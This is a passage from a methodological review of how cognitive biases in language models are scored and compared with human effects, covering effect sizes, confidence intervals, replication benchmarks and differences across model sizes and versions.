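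The positive average comes entirely from the software project, where a move from 0 to 10 percent gets the maximum score. Without that project, the average is −0.07. The negative difference in shares comes entirely from the bridge, the only project where the answer crossed the 50 percent line. The resistance score counts the film as evidence of bias, even though mentioning the money didn't change the answer and the film may have been worth finishing on its merits.

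The plain average of the four changes (10, 10, 0 and −20 points) is zero. All of these calculations are correct, so a researcher who chose between them after seeing the answers could report a sunk cost effect, its opposite or no effect.

### When opposite effects cancel

The average above is zero despite three changes, and scores also offset each other in real batteries. Malberg and colleagues' scores for GPT-4o include −0.43 for status quo bias and −0.84 for the disposition effect, the tendency to sell investments that have gained value and keep those that have lost it. A negative score here means the model preferred change. GPT-4o's average score over all 30 biases is only 0.20, partly because these two large negative scores cancel out positive ones.

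Dropping the minus sign from every test score raises GPT-4o's average to 0.37, but it also counts chance differences as bias, which is why the random baseline scored 0.54. Averaging the signed scores within each bias before dropping the signs is better, because most chance differences cancel out across the 1,000 tests Malberg and colleagues have for each bias. This method gives about 0.31 for GPT-4o on their published scores and close to zero for the random baseline.

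Averaging within a bias can still hide opposite effects in different scenarios. Huang and colleagues' battery includes judgment questions from Malberg and colleagues, answered on a scale from 0 to 100. On these questions, the cue lowered answers by an average of 4.3 points for GPT-4o mini, 7.7 for Llama 3.3 70B and 2.7 for Qwen2.5 72B. These shifts are small, yet Huang and colleagues report a bias rate of 19.8 percent for the same family of questions. Both results can be right if the cue raised some answers and lowered others. A useful report would give the average shift and the share of items that moved in each direction.

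Ranking different biases by size is also difficult. Huang and colleagues warn that their four families of biases have different metrics, so the sizes are not directly comparable. They still rank the families from most to least biased, and call the ranking robust because it is the same for all three models. But the ranking would also be the same for every model if some metrics tend to produce larger numbers than others.

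### How many independent answers there are

A score needs a confidence interval, a range that shows how much the score could vary by chance. The usual formulas assume that answers are independent, but answers to the same item are not, because the item's peculiarities affect all of them.

Knipper and colleagues give each model 2,500 prompts on confirmation bias at each temperature, made from 20 templates, each with 25 sets of details and five levels of instruction. When half the answers are biased and all 2,500 are independent, the standard error is 0.5/√2,500, or 1 percentage point. It rises to 0.5/√20, or about 11 points, if the template completely determines the answer, because there are then effectively only 20 observations. The actual standard error is somewhere between these two values.

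A standard correction estimates the equivalent number of independent answers:

effective number = n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of answers, m is the number of answers per item, and ρ measures how similar answers to the same item are. ρ is 0 if they are no more alike than answers to different items and 1 if they are identical. With 12 items, ten answers per item and ρ = 0.5, the 120 answers carry about as much information as 22 independent ones. If the model always gives the same answer to the same item, ρ is 1 and they carry only as much as 12.

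Researchers can also avoid the formula by resampling. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* uses a *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws a new set from the original data, with some entries repeated and others left out, and recalculates the effect each time. The spread of the results gives the interval. Each draw takes whole tasks, so all the answers to a task stay together. For seven of the eight models, the interval for the change in grades was entirely below zero. Some of these detectable effects were still small, with standardized magnitudes of only 0.18 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.09 for Llama 3.3 70B.

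That interval covers uncertainty about the tasks for a fixed set of eight models. It doesn't cover how the result might change with a ninth model or rephrased prompts. To claim that an effect holds across wordings, a study needs several wordings of each condition and an interval that treats each wording as a unit. Pagliaro found that many effects were statistically significant in an analysis of individual trials but failed a stricter test that compared prompt variants.

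Pairing the conditions helps when items differ a lot from each other. The researcher calculates one difference per item and measures how much those differences vary, so it no longer matters that some projects are more attractive than others. For the four projects above, the relative scores have a standard deviation of about 0.57, so their average of 0.20 has a standard error of 0.57/√4, or about 0.28, which is larger than the average.

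### When an effect never appears

Suppose that an agent answers 120 questions after a group gives the wrong answer and never once follows the group. The usual standard error is zero when the observed share is zero, which would mean that conformity is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this mistake:

interval = [p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))]/(1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of answers and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. When p = 0, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is z²/(n + z²). For 120 answers, the upper limit is 3.84/123.84, or 3.1 percent, so the result is compatible with an agent that follows the group about once in 32 trials. With ten answers, the upper limit would be 28 percent.

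Those limits again assume independent answers. If the 120 answers come from 12 items and the agent always answers an item the same way, the effective number of answers is 12 and the upper limit rises to 24 percent. We can't tell from the data which limit is closer to the truth, because ρ can't be estimated when every answer is the same. Lowering both limits requires testing more items.

A researcher can combine two Wilson intervals to get an interval for the difference between two conditions. If an agent abandons a failing project in all 100 calls that mention earlier spending and all 100 that don't, the sunk cost index is zero, with an interval of about −3.7 to 3.7 points. But the agent strongly favored abandoning the project in both conditions, so a weak cue had little chance to change its decision. A better test would use a project that the agent continues about half the time without the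 cue.

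## Comparing the agent's effect with the human effect

When a bias index is positive for both people and an agent, researchers often say that the model "replicates" the human effect. This can mean four things. The weakest is that the cue moves the agent's answers in the same direction as people's. The second is that the statistical test gives the same result for both, which usually means that both differences are significant (chance alone would rarely produce differences that large). The third is that the two effects are the same size. The fourth is that the answers have the same distribution, so each answer is as common among the agent's responses as among people's.

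If the agent's distribution of answers matches the human one in both conditions, the direction, the verdict and the average shift will match too, apart from chance and differences in sample size. But an agent can match all three while its answers are distributed very differently from people's.

### One difference, two effect sizes

Suppose 50 people read about a failing project and rate from 0 to 100 how much they want to continue it. Another 50 read the same story with a mention of the money already spent. The average ratings are 50 and 58, and the standard deviation in each group is 20. A researcher then gives each version to an agent 50 times and gets the same two averages, but a standard deviation of only 4. The standardized effect sizes (Cohen's d) are then

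people: d = (58 − 50)/20 = 0.4

agent: d = (58 − 50)/4 = 2.0

The cue moved the average by 8 points in both cases, yet the agent's effect looks five times as large when measured by d. With 50 answers per condition, the t statistic is 5d, which gives 2.0 for the people (barely significant at the 5 percent level) and 10 for the agent. A shift of only 2 points would still be significant for the agent (d = 0.5), but a study of this size would almost certainly miss it in people (d = 0.1).

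The agent's answers vary less because they all come from one model. People differ in how cautious they are and how much they know about business, and those differences are part of the human standard deviation. Suppose one person's ratings would have a standard deviation of 4 points if we could ask repeatedly, and the lasting differences between people have a standard deviation of 19.6. Variances add, so the standard deviation across a sample of 50 people would be about √(19.6² + 4²), or 20. An agent as noisy as one person would have a standard deviation of only 4 across repeated calls with one prompt.

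A model can also vary less than a single person would. At temperature 0 it may give the same answer every time, so the standard deviation is zero and d is undefined. An agent that works out the best answer will also tend to repeat it. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) cites earlier work in which agents with stronger reasoning came closer to the theoretical optimum than to the human experimental results.

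The same problem arises with choices between two options. To convert these choices to d, Liu and colleagues multiply the logarithm of the odds ratio by √3/π. For the students in the 1981 framing experiment, who chose the sure option 72 and 22 percent of the time, this gives a d of about 1.2. An agent that chose it 99 and 49 percent of the time would have the same 50-point gap but a d of about 2.6. In Chandramouli and Gernand's test, GPT-4o chose it 100 and 59 percent of the time, which would give an infinite d unless the researcher adjusted for the zero count of the other option.

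Comparing the raw shifts, which are both 8 points, avoids the problem. A researcher who needs a standardized figure can divide both shifts by the human standard deviation, which gives 0.4 for both people and the agent in the example.

### A replication of 156 experiments

Inflated effects are common in practice. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) used GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 to repeat 156 published psychology and management experiments in which participants read a scenario and respond to it, so the materials fit into a prompt. The models reproduced 73 to 81 percent of the main effects, but only 46 to 63 percent of the interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another (for example, if mentioning past spending mattered more to people who had chosen the project themselves). Replication rates were also significantly lower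 for studies on sensitive topics such as race, gender and ethics.

The models' effects were two to three times as large as people's, measured by Fisher's z, a transformation of the correlation between the cue and the response. A correlation of 0.2 in people would correspond to roughly 0.38 to 0.54 in the models. The models' confidence intervals were also narrower, as one would expect if their answers varied less.

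Most worryingly, the models produced a significant effect in 68 to 83 percent of the cases where the original researchers had found no significant effect in people. Cui and colleagues note that this could reflect cleaner data, and some of the original studies may well have missed a small but real effect. But the rate was about the same, 73 to 81 percent, for effects that people did show. Depending on which ends of the two ranges we compare, a significant result from a model was between 0.88 and 1.19 times as likely when people had shown the effect as when they had not. On these figures, a researcher can infer almost nothing from a model's significant effect about whether people will show it.

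The size of the model's effect may be more informative than the verdict. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) compares Cui and colleagues' results with those of another group, which had models estimate the effects in 70 preregistered survey experiments. Both groups found that model and human effect sizes were correlated, at roughly 0.85 in one set of studies and 0.5 in the other, and that the models overestimated the human effects. If the overestimate were consistent, a researcher could correct for it by comparing models with people on a few known effects and scaling down the models' other effects to match.

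These comparisons don't show whether individual answers match. According to *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026), which reuses Cui and colleagues' data, the archive contains the models' responses but only published summary statistics for the human participants.

### HumanStudy-Bench

Counting significant results also treats nearly identical evidence differently, because a p-value of 0.049 counts as a success and one of 0.051 as a failure. HumanStudy-Bench replaces the count with two continuous scores, one for the conclusion about whether there is an effect and one for the size of the effect.

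Liu and colleagues chose 12 classic studies from about 100 candidates. Four are about individual judgment, including the 1981 framing problems and Jacowitz and Kahneman's anchoring questions. Another four use games such as the prisoner's dilemma, and the last four come from social psychology. After the agents complete a rebuilt study, the program runs the original statistical tests on their answers. Each rebuilt study has as many simulated participants as the original had real ones. This is sensible because a researcher who can make unlimited calls to a model can add participants until almost any difference is statistically significant.

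The Probability Alignment Score (PAS) measures agreement on whether an effect exists. It starts from the Bayes factor, BF, which is how many times more probable the data are if the effect exists than if it doesn't. Starting from even odds, the probability that the effect exists is

π = BF/(1 + BF)

With π_h for the people and π_a for the agent, the score is

PAS = π_h × π_a + (1 − π_h) × (1 − π_a)

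The PAS is the probability that humans and the agent both have the effect or that neither does. In the false consensus study, the human Bayes factor is about 100 million, so π_h is almost 1. An agent with a Bayes factor of 0.15 has a π_a of 0.15/1.15 = 0.13, and its PAS is also 0.13. Liu and colleagues give 0.20 for this example, which doesn't follow from the formula. When the human evidence is evenly balanced, π_h is 0.5 and every agent scores 0.5. The version they use in practice also distinguishes positive from negative effects, so an agent with a strong effect in the wrong direction scores near zero.

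The Effect Consistency Score (ECS) measures agreement on size. It compares a list of human effect sizes with the agent's list for the same tests:

ECS = ρ × C_b

C_b = 2σ_a σ_h/(σ_a² + σ_h² + (μ_a − μ_h)²)

ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two lists, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the effect sizes in each list. The correlation shows whether effects that are large in people are also large in the agent. C_b is at most 1, and it falls when the agent's effects are too large or too small on average, or vary too much.

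For example, suppose three effects have a d of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 in people. An agent that doubles them all, to 0.8, 1.6 and 2.4, has a perfect correlation but a C_b of only 0.36, so its ECS is 0.36. An agent with 0.8, 0.4 and 1.2 has the right sizes but swaps the first two, so its C_b is 1 but its correlation and ECS are both 0.5.

Liu and colleagues tested ten models, each with four kinds of persona. The best agent on one score was not the best on the other:

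| Agent | PAS | ECS |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, given an age, gender and education | 0.531 (highest) | 0.143 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, told only that it is a human participant | 0.363 | 0.265 (highest) |
| GPT-5 Nano, no persona | 0.359 | 0.253 |

All of these scores are low. The average PAS was 0.397, although a perfect imitation of the human participants would score close to 1, because the human evidence for nearly all the chosen effects is overwhelming. Most scores on individual tests were close to either 0 or 1, which means that agents reproduced some effects closely and missed others almost completely. Low variance could help explain this, since an agent whose answers hardly vary will give overwhelming evidence of an effect if the cue changes its answers even slightly, and no evidence if it doesn't.

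PAS doesn't penalize low variance in itself. The agent with a d of 2.0 in the sunk cost example would get a nearly perfect score if the human evidence were strong. Liu and colleagues chose this because they want to reward an agent that captures the effect even if its answers vary less than people's. PAS alone is therefore not enough for a researcher who needs simulated answers to vary as much as people's do.

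To find out how high an ECS could reasonably be, Liu and colleagues simulated pairs of human studies with the original sample sizes. Two such studies scored about 0.93 against each other, and the best agent's score of 0.265 was 29 percent of that. The simulation assumes that the published effects are correct, but later studies of some classic experiments, including the framing problem, found much smaller effects. A real human replication would therefore probably score lower than 0.93, though it would have to be very poor to score as low as the best agent.

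The main weakness was the correlation, which was 0.31 or lower for every agent. Claude Haiku 4.5, the best agent on ECS, had a C_b of 0.90 but a correlation of 0.29. Its effects were about the right size overall, but they mostly weren't larger or smaller where the human effects were. The low correlation matters to anyone who wants to use agents to choose which cues to test on people, because the agents would need to rank the effects correctly.

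These results seem to conflict with those of Cui and colleagues, whose models consistently exaggerated the human effects. The choice of studies may explain some of the difference. Famous experiments tend to have large published effects, which agents have less room to exceed. Uniformly strong effects are also harder to rank than a mix of strong and weak ones.

### Similar averages, different answers

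Very different sets of answers can match closely on a summary statistic. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, compared models with people on nine experiments from operations management, the study of how businesses handle things like stock, queues and suppliers. The human baseline was unusually good because several research groups had recently repeated all nine experiments at different sites. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao tested 11 models, including GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and several sizes of Llama and Qwen 2.5, and counted an effect as reproduced if it was significant at the 1 percent level in the right direction. Qwen 2.5 72B reproduced seven of the nine.

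They compared all the answers using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the answers in one set would have to move to match the other set. If three people order 5, 10 and 15 units of stock and an agent orders 10 units three times, both averages are 10. But two of the agent's answers would have to move by 5 units to match the people's, so the distance is 10/3, or about 3.3.

Every model differed noticeably from people on this measure. For Llama 3.3 70B, the difference in spread accounted for more than 70 percent of the distance in four of the nine experiments. In one of these experiments, participants decide how much of a product to order before they know the demand. People order less than the optimum when the profit margin is high and more when it is low. Nearly all the models reproduced both tendencies, but in the high-profit condition even the strong models chose from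 a handful of quantities, while people's orders covered a wide range. A company that tested its warehouse on simulated managers like these would miss the unusually large or small orders that cause most of the problems.

The averages can also mislead when they match only in direction. In another experiment, participants forecast demand from past sales. A score measured how strongly they reacted to recent changes, and its ideal value was 0 in a stable market and 0.94 in an unstable one. People averaged 0.59 and 0.89, so they overreacted in the stable market and underreacted slightly in the unstable one. GPT-4 scored 0.16 and 0.33, so it had the same two biases. But its overreaction was less than a third of the human one, and its underreaction was about 12 times as large (0.61 below the ideal, compared with 0.05 for people). GPT-4 reacted less than people in both markets, which made it look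 less biased in the stable market and much more biased in the unstable one.

Experiments with several interacting participants were the hardest for the models to reproduce. In one, customers decide whether to buy a product with a waiting time, and some of them may know the product's quality. If informed customers are around, a short wait suggests a bad product and a long wait suggests a good one. When informed customers might be present, GPT-4's purchases at the shortest wait fell from 100 to 12 percent, and DeepSeek-V3's purchases at a three-week wait rose from 1 to 89 percent. No model reproduced both of the effects seen in humans.

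A more recent model did better in a simpler experiment. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) used data from 522 people who rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Some participants also saw a label with an AI system's assessment of the headline. For each rating, a model received the headline, any label and a description of the participant, then gave its own rating at temperature 0. The label raised ratings in people and in all three models, and each effect was significant.

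The effect was much larger in Llama 3.2 3B than in people, and slightly smaller in GPT-5.2 and Gemma 2 9B. Hoq and Weninger report partial eta squared, the share of the variation that a factor explains after setting aside the other factors. Partial eta squared was 0.003 for people, 0.002 for GPT-5.2, 0.001 for Gemma and 0.168 for Llama. Llama's figure is 56 times the human one, but this ratio exaggerates the difference because the measure is squared. Converted roughly to Cohen's d, the effects are 0.1 for people and 0.9 for Llama.

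People also rated headlines that favored their own political side about half a point higher than headlines that favored the other side. GPT-5.2 reproduced 86 percent of this gap and Gemma 36 percent, while Llama, which responded far too strongly to the label, showed no gap. However, the participant's politics affected Llama's response to the label more than it did in people (partial eta squared was 0.011, compared with 0.002). A single "human-likeness" score would hide these differences by averaging Llama's excessive responses with the missing one.

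### When the agent is more biased than people

Some biases are stronger in models than in people even when the effects are not divided by a standard deviation. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave 22 realistic dilemmas to models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. In dilemmas that set a moral rule against a better overall outcome, the models showed a stronger omission bias (a preference for doing nothing over acting) than people did. In dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good, the models were more altruistic than people. The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, lists the models as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, and describes prompts that asked them either to give advice or to answer as a research participant.

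A second study with 474 people found the omission bias again, and also found that most of the models tended to answer "no", a bias that people did not have. The models' advice could therefore change with the wording of the question, which makes the omission bias harder to measure. For example, if a model answers yes to "Should I act?" in 20 percent of calls and yes to "Should I do nothing?" in 40 percent, it favors inaction in 80 percent of calls under the first wording but only 40 percent under the second. The average, 60 percent, is a better estimate of its omission bias. A researcher who used only the first wording would overstate the bias, because 80 percent is three times as far from an even split as 60 percent.

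Cheung and colleagues found both biases again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. They then compared models with and without the additional training that turns a language model into a chatbot, and concluded that this training is the likely source of both biases. If so, human writing alone does not explain why the models are more biased than people. *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) describes a similar result from a medical study, in which the models' biases in clinical recommendations were often larger than those of practicing doctors.

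Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, tested two language models for an inconsistency that earlier researchers had found in people. When people are asked whether a man or a woman is the doctor, they take into account that more doctors are men, but they condemn someone else, "Person X", for doing the same. Vitali and Banaji gave both tasks to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the same conversation, and repeated this 840 times with each model. They first asked the model to estimate the chance that a man or a woman who had spoken to air traffic control was the pilot rather than the flight attendant. After some unrelated questions, they told it that a man and a woman had both performed surgery, and that Person X thought the man was more likely to be a doctor.

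The model then rated X's statement from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence. The median human ratings were between 3 and 4. GPT-4o's were 2 and Claude's were 1 on all four scales. Claude rated fairness and justness 1 every time, so the planned statistical test was impossible.

Whether this is hypocrisy depends on the model's estimate of how many nurses perform surgery. Suppose the man and the woman are each either a doctor or a nurse, and that before hearing about the surgery, someone thinks the chance of being a doctor is 70 percent for the man and 30 percent for the woman. If half of doctors and 5 percent of nurses perform surgery, Bayes' rule raises these chances to 96 and 81 percent, and Person X is right. But if nurses never perform surgery, both chances are 100 percent and X is wrong. In an earlier experiment, the models' estimate of the share of nurses who perform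 surgery was exactly 0 in at least 99 percent of trials, whereas people thought that some nurses do. X's statement is therefore inaccurate by the models' own estimates, and a low rating for accuracy is consistent with them. It's less clear that these estimates justify rating the statement as unfair and unintelligent as the scale allows.

The models' condemnation also did not vary by profession as people's did. People were less critical of X when the job was butcher or firefighter, and their disapproval was not significant for construction workers. Both models condemned X strongly in all three cases.

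In another experiment, the agents decided how much of a small sum to give to X. Claude gave nothing when X said that the man was more likely to be a doctor and 15 cents when X said that both were equally likely. GPT-4o gave 14 cents in the first case and 15 in the second. That one-cent difference was statistically significant and in the same direction as the human difference, so GPT-4o replicated the effect by the usual criterion.

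## How scores differ across models, sizes and versions

A bias score describes one model at one time, so it doesn't show whether larger or newer models are generally less biased. Four test batteries have covered enough models to address that question, but their results don't agree.

### Preferences and beliefs in twelve models

In a January 2026 paper, Bini and colleagues tested three models from each of four families: a large model, a smaller version of it and a predecessor. All twelve date from 2024 or earlier.

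Larger and newer models answered preference questions more like humans and belief questions more rationally. Of the six preference questions, Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three and the large Claude 3 Opus to four. Of the ten belief questions, Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash to five and the large Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten.

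The four large models still differed a great deal from each other. For seven of the sixteen questions, this table gives the share of each model's 100 answers that matched the typical human mistake:

| Bias | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing sensitivity (taking a sure gain but gambling over a loss) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Loss aversion (weighing a loss more than an equal gain) | 0% | 66% | 88% | 0% |
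| Narrow framing (judging one choice in isolation) | 81% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Ambiguity aversion (avoiding unknown odds) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hyperbolic discounting (special impatience for immediate rewards) | 0% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Confirmation bias (Wason's cards) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| Anchoring | 0% | 57% | 0% | 100% |

Most of the figures are 0 or 100 percent, so 100 calls usually reveal little more than one. A count such as "four of six" is therefore based on about six separate answers, and rewording one question could change it.

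Bini and colleagues also estimated average differences across all four families. The newer models were 23 percentage points less likely than the older ones to answer a preference question rationally, but 41 points more likely to answer a belief question rationally. The large models were 33 points less likely than the smaller models of the same generation to answer a preference question rationally, but 24 points more likely to answer a belief question rationally. The estimates for preferences are imprecise because there are only six preference questions. The 95 percent interval for the 23-point difference runs from nearly zero to about 46 points.

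Another weakness of the size comparison is that it treats GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4. Bini and colleagues list no parameter count for GPT-4o (the number of values a model learns in training, and the usual measure of its size), and it scores slightly higher than GPT-4 on the general knowledge test they report. The Llama pair is a better test of size, since the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 have similar designs and training data.

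Compared with GPT models, Gemini models were 23 points less likely to answer preference questions rationally, and Llama models were 25 points less likely to answer belief questions rationally. Claude models didn't differ detectably from GPT models on either type of question.

The two tasks from experimental economics only partly support the pattern. In one, a model received 40 past values of a random series and forecast the next ones. People tend to expect a high or low value to persist longer than it does. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash made this mistake when forecasting one step ahead, while the larger models in their families mostly did not. But the larger models also made it when forecasting five steps ahead, or when the prompt gave more detail about how the series worked.

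In the other task, the models looked at stock charts and decided how much to invest. People invest more when the visually striking parts of a chart show good returns. Bini and colleagues report that the larger models depended more strongly on this feature, as people do, but only Claude 3 Opus clearly moved in the human direction. The smaller GPT and Gemini models invested less in such stocks, and the estimated effect for the larger ones was still slightly below zero, so it would be more accurate to say that the larger GPT and Gemini models went against the human pattern less strongly.

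### What might cause the split

Bini and colleagues conjecture that larger and newer models are more human-like about preferences because developers rely increasingly on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of training that rewards answers people like. They also conjecture that these models are more rational about beliefs because more data and computing power help the models find the statistically correct answer.

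The second conjecture is plausible, since the belief questions have correct answers and better models get more questions right. The first is harder to assess. According to the paper's list, all twelve models received some training on human feedback, so having that training can't explain why they differ, and nobody outside the companies knows how much each model received. Evidence from other studies is mixed. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* cites one study in which intuitive biases of earlier GPT models weakened or disappeared in ChatGPT, and another in which training a model to follow instructions introduced biases it didn't have before.

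Asking a model to be rational makes much less difference than changing the model. When Bini and colleagues told the models to think of themselves as a rational investor who uses expected utility theory, the share of rational answers rose by 4.3 percentage points for preferences and 3.3 for beliefs. They then added a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings on human mistakes and told the models to avoid those mistakes. On the three questions about prospect theory, rational answers fell by 29 points compared with the simple instruction, and human-like answers rose by 20. The models may have imitated the human behavior described in the summary.

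### Size in a battery of 45 models

Knipper and colleagues tested many more models, up to GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 2025, and collected almost 2.9 million responses. The average share of biased answers ranged from 17.8 percent for o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, to 57.3 percent for Qwen2.5 0.5B, which has half a billion parameters. (Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer.)

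Larger models generally gave fewer biased answers. The Qwen2.5 family shows this well, since it comes in seven sizes. The scores below are for bias resistance, so higher is better:

| Parameters | Average of eight biases | Framing | Interpretation | Prospect theory | Representativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
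| 3 billion | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 7 billion | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| 14 billion | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| 32 billion | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| 72 billion | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.41 |

The average stops improving at 32 billion parameters, and Knipper and colleagues found that scores generally leveled off in the same way across their models. On representativeness, the tendency to judge by resemblance to a stereotype, the three largest Qwen models did worse than the four smallest. Across all the models, size accounted for 20 percent of the variation in scores for interpretation bias, 12 percent for framing and less than 1 percent for representativeness.

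The representativeness questions may be a poor test of larger models. In one, a model must say whether casually dressed Benjamin or formally dressed James is more likely to be a photographer. The unbiased answer is that it could be either. Gemma 2 9B chose Benjamin because it associated his clothes and tattoos with creative work. If clothes are even weak evidence of a person's job, a model that knows more about the world has more reason to give the answer that counts as biased.

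One of the paper's headline numbers on model size is misleading. According to the abstract, models with more than 32 billion parameters can reduce bias "in 39.5% of cases", and according to the conclusion, they reduce it by up to 39.5 percent. That number is the gap between the most and least biased models (57.3 − 17.8). The least biased model is o4-mini, whose size OpenAI has not published, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of model size.

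Reasoning models did better mainly on framing. Whether a model was a reasoning model accounted for 21.5 percent of the variation in framing scores, but less than 4 percent of the variation for any other bias. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the makers of Qwen, scored 0.82 on framing, compared with 0.60 for the same-sized Qwen2.5 32B. The framing questions often require a conversion, as in the choice between two surgeons, and a model that writes out its steps is more likely to make it. However, the 70-billion-parameter Llama version of DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, had almost the same average score as the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B (both 0.74).

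### What a ranking leaves out

The same group publishes an online league table, Bridge-AI Lab's *Ranking LLMs on Cognitive Biases*, where visitors can choose a temperature and see how scores change with the amount of detail in the prompt. In the paper's results, o4-mini has the highest average score at 0.822, followed by GPT-4.1 at 0.821. The two models differ much more on framing and overattribution. On framing, o4-mini scored 0.94 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.81. On overattribution, which matters to someone screening job candidates, GPT-4.1 scored 0.89 and o4-mini scored 0.66. The test conditions also differed slightly, because o4-mini can't run at a temperature below 1.0 and most of the other models ran at 0.2.

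Huang and colleagues found that the ranking of models varied even more from bias to bias in the CogBias battery, which they ran on GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Qwen had the smallest average shift on judgment questions, but its choice between two texts depended on their order in 66 percent of cases, compared with 56 percent for Llama and 30 percent for GPT-4o mini. On ambiguous questions about social groups, where the correct answer is that nobody can tell, GPT-4o mini was right 90.6 percent of the time, Llama 89.6 percent and Qwen 83.3 percent. All three chose the first option in a list of opinions 77 to 79 percent of the time.

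Qwen again looks better in a test of pressure from the user. Gutiérrez-Mandingorra and colleagues asked models yes-or-no questions, then suggested a wrong answer in a follow-up message. Qwen 2.5 changed its answers less than GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 or DeepSeek-V2, but some of the answers it kept were already wrong.

### Two large batteries that disagree

Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models, all from 2024 or earlier, and found no clear relationship between bias and either size or general ability. Average scores, ignoring sign, ranged from 0.32 to 0.41. Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mistral Large and the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B were among the models that scored 0.32. The Llama 3.1 models scored 0.35 with 8 billion parameters, 0.41 with 70 billion and 0.37 with 405 billion.

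This seems to contradict Knipper and colleagues, and the conflict is just as clear for individual models. Llama 3.1 70B was the most biased of Malberg and colleagues' 20 models, but ranked twelfth best among Knipper and colleagues' 45. Llama 3.2 1B shared the lowest bias score in one study and had the second-worst average in the other. Nine models appear to be in both studies. The correlation between their average bias scores in the two studies is about −0.35, so models that looked more biased in one tended to look slightly less biased in the other. Without Llama 3.2 1B, which failed to choose an option in a third of Malberg and colleagues' tests, the correlation is about −0.16. There is no sign of a positive relationship, though nine models are too few to rule out a modest one.

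Some of the conflict comes from how the studies score bias. Knipper and colleagues have no control condition, so a model that misunderstands a question can choose the biased answer and lose points. This penalizes small models, which misunderstand more. Malberg and colleagues compare two versions of each question, so a misunderstanding that affects both in the same way cancels out. A small model may also miss the cue and appear unbiased. Ignoring whether a bias score is positive or negative also makes real differences between models harder to see.

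The results also depend on the test questions. Many of Knipper and colleagues' questions have an answer that a capable model can work out or recall, such as which surgeon's patients survive more often or whether flying is safer than driving. In most of Malberg and colleagues' tests, a manager has to make a decision with no correct answer, such as how much of a budget to allocate. Greater capability doesn't help a model determine what that number should be, so there is less reason for size to help.

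The same distinction may explain why larger models were less biased in Knipper and colleagues' test of prospect theory but less rational in Bini and colleagues' test. In Knipper and colleagues' coin example, doing the arithmetic gives a model a reason to take the gamble. In Bini and colleagues' pair of gambles, arithmetic doesn't favor either option, so the model has to rely on something like a taste for risk, which training on human text and human feedback could easily make more humanlike.

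In all four studies, every model tested showed some bias, and a model's score on one bias poorly predicted its score on another.

### Are newer models less biased?

Sometimes newer models are less biased, but it depends on the bias. Knipper and colleagues didn't set out to study successive versions, but their results include three pairs in which one model replaced another:

| Older and newer model | Average resistance | Framing | Interpretation | Confirmation |
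|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.74 → 0.74 | 0.59 → 0.70 | 0.77 → 0.67 | 0.99 → 0.98 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, QwQ-32B | 0.71 → 0.80 | 0.85 → 0.82 | 0.68 → 0.87 | 0.90 → 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 → 0.73 | 0.32 → 0.68 | 0.62 → 0.73 | 1.00 → 0.97 |

The two Llama models have the same size and almost the same average, but the newer one is better on framing and worse on interpretation. In each of the other two pairs, the newer model is better overall but slightly worse on at least one bias. Small changes in score mean little; the interpretation questions, for example, come from only 20 templates, so changing the answers to two of them would move a model's score by 10 points, as much as the newer Llama lost.

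Malberg and colleagues' results include larger reversals. Between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, the anchoring score rose from 0.35 to 0.60, and the loss aversion score from 0.06 to 0.62. Survivorship bias, the mistake of learning only from the cases that succeeded, rose from −0.01 to 0.79. The bandwagon effect fell from 0.80 to 0.66, and hindsight bias from 0.48 to 0.34. GPT-4o may owe some of its high scores to greater skill, since a model has to understand that a story is about successful companies to be misled by it. This comparison may also be distorted because GPT-4o wrote the details of the test scenarios. Malberg and colleagues expected any such effect to help GPT-4o.

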